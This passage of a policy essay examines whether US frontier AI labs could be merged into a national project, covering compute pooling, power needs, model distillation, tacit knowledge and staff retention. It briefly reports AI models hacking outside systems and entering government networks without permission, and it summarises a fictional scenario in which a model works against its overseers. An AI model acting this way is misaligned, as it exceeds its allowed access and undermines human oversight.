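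Another argument for inevitability is that one lab will pull so far ahead that nobody can catch it. A lab whose AI does most of its research might improve its models faster, use them to speed up research further, and turn a lead of a few months into a decisive strategic advantage. To reduce this risk, Hadshar and Davidson propose outside oversight of how the leader trains and uses its models. They would also require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips. Each time the leader moved ahead by another factor of ten, rivals could buy its previous best model.

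These remedies would work only if the government could quickly enforce them against the most powerful company in the country. Selling weights to more companies would also give spies more places to steal them. The problem has become less hypothetical since 2024. In September 2026, Anthropic said that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). But if a lab won in this way, the country would have one leading project without a merger, because the other labs would keep their staff and computers.

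The remaining argument, from Aschenbrenner, is that national security will bring the government in. Hadshar and Davidson agree, but argue that the government can be heavily involved through defense contracts and public-private partnerships without creating a single project. The history of the Pentagon's suppliers supports their argument.

These replies are enough to reject the claim that centralization is inevitable, but it could still be likely. Hadshar and Davidson themselves call it plausible. They present their work as a rough note, and admit that they are not very close to the US government and could be wrong about what it will do. They also agree that if a single project were certain to come, it would be better to start designing a good one now.

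### His dates and the record to December 2026

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have done well. When he wrote, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 60% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and he expected the next generation or two of models to master it. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* records a score of 94% in May 2026. He also correctly predicted that models would improve greatly if they could work on a problem for longer, and that power would limit American data centers more than chips would.

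Aschenbrenner expected a frightening event to alarm Washington, perhaps AI hacking critical systems on its own or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the labs. The first has partly happened. OpenAI's models hacked outside systems in 2026, months after executives had dismissed internal warnings, according to press reports summarized in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Hashim and colleagues also reported that security researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI and reach many of its algorithmic secrets. Their success is consistent with his low opinion of the labs' defenses, although they were not Chinese spies.

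The somber mood that Aschenbrenner predicted for 2026 or 2027 has reached the public and parts of Congress. In a September poll cited by Hashim and colleagues, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills that were before Congress by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave the companies separate. Most measures in the strictest bill, the SAFE AI Act, would take effect only after 18 months, which supports Aschenbrenner's complaint that regulation is slow, but its emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once.

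Aschenbrenner imagined a frightened government pressuring reluctant labs. In September 2026, the leaders of the major AI companies wanted more government involvement than President Trump would give them. When they called for slower development and federal legislation, he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China.

On September 29, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Musk met Trump at the White House and signed a voluntary accord with him (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). All five frontier labs were therefore represented, and they had "voluntarily" agreed to something, much as Aschenbrenner expected. But they agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review the results, not to the Project. Trump called the accord "morally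 binding". The same day, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which is Aschenbrenner's word.

Officials have nevertheless become steadily more involved. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test new models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The choice of an intelligence chief fits Aschenbrenner's forecast, but the choice of the FTC chairman fits it less well, because the FTC is one of the two agencies that enforce antitrust law against mergers.

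Days later, the administration required AI companies to report security incidents, after an Anthropic model had entered government networks without permission. The administration did not specify penalties, according to AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026). In December the task force and the companies set deadlines for the accord. The companies are to hire auditors by December 31, with January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Hashim and colleagues go further and describe government approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach. If they are right, Washington already has a say over when frontier models reach the public, without having combined any labs.

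Some people want the government to take over the labs for reasons other than Aschenbrenner's. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman urges the left to expropriate the AI companies. One of his complaints is that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, the part of the government that Aschenbrenner expects to run the Project.

International policy has mostly been the opposite of what Aschenbrenner forecast. There is no coalition of democracies to build AGI. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that the administration scrapped a major rule on chip exports in May 2025, and that Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China in return for a 25% levy. The administration also approved large shipments of chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, although Aschenbrenner had argued against building the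 most important clusters in the Gulf. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

| What Aschenbrenner expected | His date | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025 or 2026 | Came true |
| A frightening demonstration, such as autonomous hacking | Before the Project | Came true in part |
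| A somber mood in Washington | About 2026 or 2027 | True of many in Congress, but not of the president |
| A coalition of democracies | No separate date | Has not happened |
| Trillions from Congress | No separate date | Has not happened |
| Labs merged and the Project under way | Between late 2026 and 2028 | Has not happened, but not overdue until the end of 2028 |
| An intelligence explosion under way | 2028 or 2029 | Not yet due |
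| Superintelligence | By 2030 | Not yet due |

The lack of a merger so far is only weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast, because the period it covers has barely begun. The forecast is also hard to test early. He expects governments to seem inactive until they suddenly act, so two more years of inaction would be consistent with a merger in late 2028. The Manhattan Project is a rough guide to the timing, since the full project began a little over two years after Einstein's letter. If the September 2026 accord turned out to be the equivalent of that letter, a full AGI project would begin around the end of 2028, the latest date Aschenbrenner allows.

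A late start would also limit the form the project could take. A new trillion-dollar cluster would take years to build, even at record speed, whereas Congress was able to send money to households within weeks in 2020. A government that moved in 2028 and wanted results by 2030 would have to rely on companies' existing data centers.

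## How much computing power would a merger pool?

A merged project could train a larger model than any one lab could, because it could use all the labs' chips. In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could finish a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. This would be about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and 500 times that used to train xAI's Grok 3, the largest known run when they wrote.

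Most of that growth would have happened without a national project. Frontier training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, an ordinary lab would train a run 500 times the size of Grok 3's in 2029, about four and a half years after Grok 3's release in February 2025. Berg and Ho therefore estimate that a national project would get there about two years sooner, and they attribute only about one of those years to consolidation itself.

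### The two calculations

In their first calculation, Berg and Ho assume that the project spends the same share of GDP as Apollo did, or $244 billion a year, for three years.

1. Hardware takes 80% of the budget, or about $195 billion a year.
2. In the first year a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, which implies a price of about $45,000 for one Nvidia H100 chip. Chips then give 1.3 times as much per dollar each year. Three years of purchases therefore come to 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times the first year's, or 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second.
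3. Chips calculate about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit ones, which raises the total to 3.4 × 10²² FLOP per second.
4. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. At full speed, the chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in that time.
5. Chips in a large run often wait for data, so Berg and Ho assume that they reach 40% of full speed. The result is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

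The second calculation starts from the chips that American companies were going to buy anyway. Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and projected from Nvidia's sales that companies would add about $230 billion a year. Together, these come to about 27 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures AI chips by the number of H100s that would match their speed. They estimated that a training run on these chips would use 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With the first calculation's 40% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, however, those chips would perform only about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to Berg and Ho's headline figure.

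The budget in the first calculation nearly equals the private purchases in the second, as Berg and Ho point out. So the run would be larger because one organization would control the country's chips and use them on one model, not because a government would buy more chips than the market would have.

Some of the assumptions are generous. A 100-day run that ends in December 2027 has to start in September, so chips that arrive in the autumn would be too late to use. The 80% share for hardware may also be high. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data center, and at that share the first calculation would give about 0.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. However, Berg and Ho left out Google's own chips, which made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024, and including them would raise the estimate.

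### What pooling adds by itself

In a note, Berg and Ho isolate the effect of consolidation by assuming that the project gets no help with energy and gives its largest run the same share of its compute as labs do now. Consolidation would still multiply the compute behind the largest run by four or five. At fourfold growth a year, that equals about a year of growth. The other year seems to come mostly from putting nearly every chip into one run, whereas a lab divides its chips among experiments, several models and its customers.

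A merger can multiply compute only once. Suppose that the largest lab has 1 unit of compute today and quadruples it every year, to 4, 16 and 64 units. If a merger multiplies its compute by four, the merged project has 4 units today, then 16, 64 and 256. Its lead stays at one year because there are no more labs to absorb. In general, the time gained in years is log *m* / log *g*, where *m* is the factor by which the merger multiplies compute and *g* is the factor by which compute grows each year.

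The lead could also shrink. If the merged project's computing power grew only threefold a year, perhaps because it no longer had rivals to keep up with, an outside lab whose computing power still grew fourfold a year would catch up in less than five years. A one-year lead might still matter a great deal if it came at the right moment, for instance just as AI systems were taking over AI research.

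Berg and Ho had to infer how much compute each lab had. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, published in September 2026, provides better figures. It estimates how much compute each lab was using at the end of 2025, whether or not the lab owned the machines. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab 1 million and SpaceX's lab 0.62 million. The total was 6.1 million, or 3.5 times OpenAI's compute. The DeepMind figure is especially uncertain and could be as high as 2.5 million. DeepMind would then be the largest lab, and a merger of all five would have only 2.8 times its compute.

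Five merged labs would still control a minority of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming that chips take three months to install. Much of the computing power the five labs didn't use ran smaller companies' models, openly released models, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. This suggests that the country had about 11.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what the five labs used.

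| Compute pooled, end of 2025 | Multiple of OpenAI's compute | Time gained if compute grows fourfold a year | Time gained if compute doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.7 | 5 months | 9 months |
| All five frontier labs | 3.5 | 11 months | 22 months |
| All AI chips running in the United States | 6.6 | 16 months | 33 months |

Berg and Ho's factor of four or five lies between the last two rows. Merging the labs alone would fall a little short of it. To exceed it, the government would also have to take chips from cloud customers and from the rest of Meta and Google, a much larger intervention than merging five labs.

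The table's last column matters because growth may slow. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's total grew. Epoch AI points out that this can't last. If the top two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as factories make chips. Each doubling of compute from a merger would then save more time, but a merger could provide fewer doublings. For example, a lab that already used 40% of the country's compute could multiply it by at most 2.5 by taking all the rest.

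Without any merger, Google could multiply DeepMind's computing power by nearly as much as a merger of all five labs would multiply OpenAI's, if it gave DeepMind all of its AI compute. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than three times what DeepMind used. Google Cloud accounts for about half of Google's AI compute, and part of the rest runs products such as recommendation systems. Google has a commercial reason not to reassign the cloud machines, since customers including Anthropic pay for them.

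### Can the pooled chips train one model?

The chips counted in a total of H100-equivalents are not interchangeable. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, which make up almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Anthropic uses Nvidia chips, TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Trainium accounted for about half of Anthropic's electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Each family has its own software and high-speed links between chips. To run one training job across all three, engineers would have to rewrite much of the code and keep the faster chips from waiting for the slower ones.

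If a merged project did its pre-training only on Nvidia chips, it could use those of OpenAI, SpaceX and Meta, whose fleets are mostly Nvidia. Those three had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, roughly twice what OpenAI had alone. If computing power grows fourfold a year, that increase equals about six months of growth, compared with 11 months from pooling all the chips. The project could still use the TPUs and Trainium chips for experiments, for serving customers, and for generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning, since many copies of a model can work on separate problems without exchanging much data.

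The chips' locations would also make a single training run difficult. In pre-training, chips have to repeatedly combine their adjustments to the model's weights, which is much easier inside one building than between states. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data center in the world is Colossus 2, which SpaceX has been expanding toward about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. A run on 27 million would need about 19 sites of that size, so the project would have to train across many distant sites or build a far larger one.

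Berg and Ho point out that preparing for a very large run takes time. A lab first trains a series of smaller models to check that its methods still work as the scale increases. These "derisking" runs have to happen in order, because each one informs the next, and more money does little to shorten the sequence. Berg and Ho suggest that this partly explains why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than expected. A project that jumped from Grok 3's size to a run 500 times larger would need several such steps, or would have to risk 100 days of the nation's compute on untested methods. If a merged project spent six months on tests and on reorganizing five labs, it would lose more than half of the 11 months it had gained.

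Labs also need their chips to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and the other half for inference for about a billion users. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

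If the merged project kept serving all the labs' customers, perhaps half of its 6.1 million H100-equivalents would be free for research. That would be about 3.5 times what OpenAI had for research, if the other labs divided their compute in the same way. But the 100-day run that Berg and Ho describe, in which every chip works on one model, would require the project to cut off its customers and lose the revenue that pays for the machines.

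### How much power would the run need?

Berg and Ho found that electricity would not be the main obstacle, even if all the chips sat in one place, because a run on 27 million H100-equivalents would need only 7.4 gigawatts (GW). New York City uses 5.7 GW on average. The 7.4 GW estimate is probably too low by a factor of about two and a half.

An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Cooling and other losses add 10%, bringing the total to about 1,400 watts per chip. At that rate, 27 million chips would need 38 GW. Berg and Ho assume that newer chips do 40% more work per watt each year, which lowers the requirement to about 18.5 GW. They then multiply by 0.4 to get 7.4 GW, because the chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

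The last step assumes that a chip doing 40% of its maximum arithmetic also draws 40% of its maximum power. But a chip that is waiting for data still powers its memory and its links to other chips, so it probably draws most of its rated power. Engineers also have to build enough electrical supply for when all the chips are busy. Without the factor of 0.4, the run needs 18.5 GW, more than three times New York City's average electricity demand. Servers seldom draw their full rated power continuously, so the real average would be somewhat lower.

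Other estimates are closer to the higher figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculates that about 15 million H100-equivalents would draw over 10 GW, not counting the overheads of servers and buildings. At that rate, 27 million would draw 18 GW. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) estimates 750 watts per H100-equivalent for chips made in 2025, falling to 550 watts for those made in 2027, which gives between 15 and 20 GW. The budget also supports the higher figure. By Epoch AI's figures, a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip, so 18.5 GW would cost about $700 billion, close to Berg and Ho's three-year budget of $732 billion. At 7.4 GW, the same chips would cost only $280 billion, which is implausibly low.

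The correction from 7.4 GW to 18.5 GW undermines Berg and Ho's proposal for powering the project. They noted that companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired generation in 2027, which is more than enough for 7.4 GW but less than half of 18.5 GW. As an alternative, they suggested expanding one of two large sites already under construction, in Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, with power from nearby plants. This would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's at 7.4 GW, and about 10% or 29% at 18.5 GW. A government with emergency powers might be able to divert 10% of Texas's capacity, but diverting 29% of Pennsylvania's would cause a serious regional shortage.

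The correction matters much less if the chips stay where they are. Machines already running in Tennessee, Indiana or Texas have a power supply, and a merger would not increase the power they use. A merged project would therefore have to either supply power to one enormous site or train across many sites.

### How the estimate has aged

Berg and Ho's figure of 27 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 now looks low. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and expected similar growth in 2026. If the United States keeps its 72% share, it will have about 27 million running near the end of 2026, a year earlier than Berg and Ho assumed.

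By the end of 2027, a single lab might have most of that amount. OpenAI expects its data centers to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If that means 12 GW, OpenAI could run between 16 and 22 million H100-equivalents at Dean's rates. Company forecasts are often optimistic. But if OpenAI comes close, it could attempt a training run almost as large as the one Berg and Ho thought would require the whole country's chips, though it would have to divert the chips that serve its customers for 100 days.

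Spending has also overtaken their scenario. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. That equals about 3% of US GDP, nearly four times Apollo's share at its peak, although some of the money goes to data centers abroad. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, and between $720 billion and $740 billion in their plans for the year. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) put the AI share for a similar group of companies at about 75%. If the same share applied to these four, their planned AI spending would be about $550 billion, more than twice the yearly budget Berg and Ho gave a national project.

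### What would public money add?

If the government spent another $244 billion a year on top of $1 trillion, it could buy about a quarter more compute, provided manufacturers could fill the orders. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, which means it grows by a quarter in about three months. Supply was tight in the first months of 2026, and the price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30% as a result. A large new buyer would at first mostly raise prices and take chips from others.

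Making more chips eventually requires more factories. In an analysis of construction times, Epoch AI estimates that a new cutting-edge chip plant takes four to five years to build, compared with one to two years for an ordinary large data center and two to three for a very large power plant. Money committed in 2027 would therefore produce little additional chip capacity before 2031. Epoch acknowledges that an "AI Manhattan Project" could shorten some of these times, for example by starting on permits before the funding is in place.

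Public money could have a faster effect by replacing the labs' customers. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter. The government could pay both companies' computing bills for about $90 billion a year, which is less than the Manhattan Project's peak year scaled to today's economy. That would free the roughly half of their compute that serves customers, without the government buying any chips. Political opposition would be strong, because hundreds of millions of people and many businesses would lose tools they use every day. The government could do this through contracts with two separate labs, so the option supports public funding more than a merger.

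Public money could also keep construction going if investors withdrew. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reported in October that the five largest technology companies were spending more on AI than their operations brought in, so they have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or use up savings to continue. An August study of Anthropic's expansion by Epoch AI found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. It may become the limit later, because once the leading labs use most of the world's chips, fourfold growth in compute would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. An Apollo-sized budget would cover only a fraction of the first year's increase.

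Much of what a government can offer costs little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends faster approval of data centers, reform of the queue for grid connections, and support for clean on-site power. These measures would help five separate labs as much as one merged project. A government could also requisition chips or energy under emergency law, and that authority would matter more for a project designed to put everything in one place.

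### The consolidation in AI 2027

The scenario AI 2027 describes in more detail how compute might move from several labs to one. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, including Dean, published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, through an intelligence explosion in 2027. AI 2027 has two endings and recommends neither. The consolidation takes place in the ending where the United States slows down.

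In the fictional scenario AI 2027, the White House has a contingency plan by late summer 2027 to take data centers from trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, the leading US lab, if the country's lead over China is in danger. In October, OpenBrain's overseers learn that its best model, Agent-4, may be working against them. They restrict it, then shut it down. Its replacement is easier to monitor but speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and the Chinese lab DeepCent catches up.

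In November the president negotiates with the other companies. Their leaders agree not to resist in return for concessions, including a place in the project. The government then uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense, to shut down the AGI projects of the five leading rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share.

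The numbers are consistent with Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, which gave the leading lab 20% of the world's compute and the other four American labs a combined 45%. Transferring about two thirds of the rivals' share would bring the leader to 50%, or 2.5 times its original share. Dean expected the leader's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, so the transfer would equal about nine months of growth, slightly less than merging all five real labs would have equaled at the end of 2025.

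Berg and Ho's project would use its new compute mainly for a larger training run, but OpenBrain would not. In Dean's forecast for a race late in 2027, AI systems do most of the research and lack enough compute to test their ideas. The leading company uses 35% of its compute for experiments and about 1% for pre-training. Pooling compute would be easier for experiments than for one large training run, because thousands of separate experiments can run on different kinds of chips in different states. The objections about mixed hardware and distant sites are therefore weaker if pooled compute is used mainly for research by AI.

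The scenario barely covers who owns the machines. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs, so a real government would have to persuade Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to accept a new tenant. Such transfers can happen without an emergency law. For example, SpaceX's deal with Anthropic, a competitor, covers all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That was about half of what SpaceX's lab had used at the end of 2025, and it gave Anthropic about a quarter more compute than Anthropic had at that time.

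## Could the labs' staff, methods and models be combined?

A merged project could use all five labs' models from its first day, but it could not combine their weights into a single model. It would instead have to choose one lab's model as a base and train it to do what the others do better. Methods are harder to pool than models because some of the researchers' knowledge is unwritten and could be lost if they resigned.

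### Why engineers can't add the weights together

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the total on. Suppose two tiny networks each use two units to subtract one number from another. In network A, unit 1 takes the first number and has an output weight of +1, while unit 2 takes the second number and has an output weight of −1. Network B has the same units in the opposite order. Given 7 and 4, both networks output 3. If an engineer averages their weights position by position, each unit takes half of each number and has an output weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 whatever the numbers are.

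Training leaves the units in each layer in an arbitrary order. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that a network with *k* layers of *n* units each has (*n*!)^*k* equivalent arrangements. A single layer of ten units has about 3.6 million.

Researchers have found ways to match up the units before averaging. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) did this for small networks, though the method failed when the networks were too narrow or had barely begun training. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, aligned several separately trained networks at once, and *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) added together the weights of networks trained on different data. But matching units one to one requires networks with the same number and width of layers. The frontier labs keep their designs secret, and their models almost certainly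 differ in both.

Adding weights has no clear meaning for models of different shapes. In *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) work around this with a tool that transfers what a small add-on set of weights has learned in one family of models, Qwen, to an add-on for another, Llama. The tool can transfer a narrow skill between families, but ordinary training worked better in their test. On tasks such as finding names in text, Llama averaged 71.4 out of 100 on a standard accuracy score with the transferred add-on, and 78.4 when it was trained on the tasks directly.

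Averaging works for models that descend from the same pre-trained model, because fine-tuning moves the weights only a little and leaves the units in their original order. Song and Zheng show that the averaged model's error exceeds the average of the two models' errors by at most *cd*²/8, where *d* is the distance between the two sets of weights and *c* limits how sharply the error can curve between them. For two models that started from different random weights, *d* is so large that the bound is too large to be useful. OpenAI can average two versions of its own model, but it would gain nothing by averaging one of them with Claude.

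### What a merged project could do instead

The quickest option is to keep all the models and send each request to whichever handles it best. This requires no training, but the project would have to maintain five systems, each with its own software and preferred chips.

To get a single model, the project would probably use distillation, in which one model, the student, learns from another, the teacher. In a common version, the student writes an answer, and at each step the training software compares the two models' probabilities for the next fragment of text. If the student gives fragment *v* a probability *p*(*v*) and the teacher gives it *q*(*v*), the student's penalty is the sum of *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)) over all fragments. The penalty is zero when the two models' probabilities match, and it grows when the student gives high probabilities to fragments that have low probabilities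 under the teacher.

Labs already use distillation to combine their own models. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialist models into one. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, compared ways to combine six specialists that all came from one model with about 35 billion weights. The best method that only combined weights recovered 42.3% of the specialists' average improvement over the original model. Their distillation recipe recovered 97.0% and used fewer than 50,000 new prompts, a tiny amount of data compared with pre-training.

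Distillation between labs would be harder. Unlike the six specialists, models from different labs don't share a design, an original model or a way of dividing text into fragments, and without the same fragments the software can't compare probabilities directly. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports that even when the teacher and student come from the same original model, distillation can work poorly if their fine-tuning was substantially different. The project could instead train the student on the teachers' finished answers, which can be done with any pair of models. When Liang and colleagues tried this, using only answers judged correct, it recovered 10.7% of the improvement. Other studies have had much better results with this method, but mostly with specialists that had stayed close to the original model.

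A merger would still make distillation between labs easier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from training competing models on their models' output, and they hide much of the models' reasoning. Engineers in a merged project could use both the output and the full reasoning.

| What the labs would pool | When it would help |
|---|---|
| The best internal model, as an assistant for every researcher | Within days |
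| Tests of ability and safety | Within weeks |
| Practice problems for reinforcement learning | In the base model's next round of fine-tuning |
| Skills in which other labs' models are stronger | After distillation into the base model |
| Pre-training data, model designs and training recipes | After a new pre-training run |

Better AI assistants could help a lab's staff considerably. In a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that those using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Staff at a lab with weaker models might gain something similar from switching, but this was a single task, and the labs' best internal models may be closer in ability than those two. The labs could also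 get this benefit without merging, by selling each other access.

The deeper gains would take months because they depend on a new pre-training run. They would also leave the project with a single model lineage, so a hidden flaw in the base model could affect everything built on it.

### How much of a lab's method is on paper?

A lab could hand over its code, training recipes and experiment records on a hard drive, but not its tacit knowledge, the know-how that people cannot fully write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded using written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

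Written records can also leave out details that nobody knew were important. When the US government wanted to make more Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads, it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. Engineers eventually recreated the process, but the product didn't work properly. The original material had depended on an impurity that its makers didn't know was important, and modern purification removed it.

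The blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, describes tacit knowledge in AI in detail in the 2026 thought experiment *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. Researchers choose some settings for a large training run on a hunch. Experiments succeed for reasons nobody can explain, and ordinary runs fail in ways that take intricate work to diagnose. According to jhallard, a rival given more chips knows immediately how to use them, but it may struggle to use an improvement designed for another lab's models.

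The labs themselves also act as if written information would be useful to their rivals. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

These observations are compatible, because how useful a document is depends on who reads it. Google's engineers could probably learn a lot from OpenAI's training records, while a new government laboratory with few experienced staff could learn much less. A voluntary merger would bring in both the documents and the people who wrote them, whereas a seizure might bring in only the documents.

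Even a friendly merger would waste some know-how. If the project chose Anthropic's model and code as its base, thousands of people from the other four labs would have to learn an unfamiliar system, and much of what they knew about diagnosing their own models would no longer be useful.

### Evidence from earlier combinations

Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 is the closest precedent. Google was under pressure from ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wanted both labs' talent and computing power behind one effort. He chose DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, to lead the combined lab. The lab released its first Gemini models in December 2023, eight months after the merger, and the largest of them two months later. By the second half of 2024, Gemini models were competing for first place in public rankings. Google was still moving teams into the lab in October 2024,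 when the group behind the Gemini app joined.

The reorganization therefore lasted at least 18 months, but the lab still produced strong models during that time. It is unclear how much the reorganization delayed them, because nobody knows how quickly two separate labs would have caught up. Brain and DeepMind also had advantages that five rival companies would start without. They had the same owner and used the same chips, and one executive could settle disputes between them.

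None of the five frontier labs has merged with another, so there is no newer merger between labs to learn from. SpaceX absorbed xAI, but SpaceX is a rocket company.

In 2025 Meta tried to build a frontier team by recruiting researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and other rivals, in a hiring war that pushed pay for the most sought-after people into the hundreds of millions of dollars (Curi 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*). jhallard cites Meta's failure to regain a place among the leading labs as evidence that a group of stars does not automatically make a team. Meta has improved since then. The standard version of its Muse Wonder model, released in October 2026, scored 44 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

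But xAI also started with researchers from other labs, in 2023, and within two years it had carried out the largest known training run, so newly assembled teams can evidently work. A merger would be closer to Meta's case, though, because Meta added highly paid newcomers to an existing organization, while xAI built its team from scratch around one plan.

Research on other industries suggests that mergers drive workers away and weaken research. In *Predictable Exodus* (2018), the management scholar J. Daniel Kim found that 33% of workers at acquired American startups left within a year, compared with 12% of the buyers' ordinary new hires. One reason is that acquired workers never chose their new employer. In *Mergers and Innovation in Big Pharma* (2009), the economist Carmine Ornaghi found that drug companies that merged did worse in research afterward than similar companies that did not. Companies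 often merge because their research is already in trouble, so the merger may not have caused all of the difference. Frontier labs are growing quickly, but a government-backed merger would still give most of their workers, like those at the acquired startups, an employer they had not chosen.

### Would the staff stay?

Frontier researchers change jobs easily. California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, and the labs compete hard for the same people. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reported two departures in one week of June 2026, those of Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure model AlphaFold. Google had brought Shazeer back less than two years earlier through a reported $2.7 billion deal with his startup.

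Pay would not necessarily keep core researchers in a national project. jhallard writes that a surprising share of them already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and care more about the mission and the problems they work on. Federal salaries would be a small fraction of what they earn now, although a joint venture of private companies could keep paying market rates.

Security rules would exclude other staff. Normally only US citizens can hold a security clearance, and the investigation for the highest level can take many months. Many of the labs' staff work on visas or hold a second citizenship. The Manhattan Project made exceptions for people it needed, such as Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when he built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942. It also accepted Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, who gave the bomb's design to the Soviet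 Union. A merged AI project would face the same trade-off between expertise and security with far more people, and it could not simply move the work to cleared staff if the uncleared staff held the tacit knowledge.

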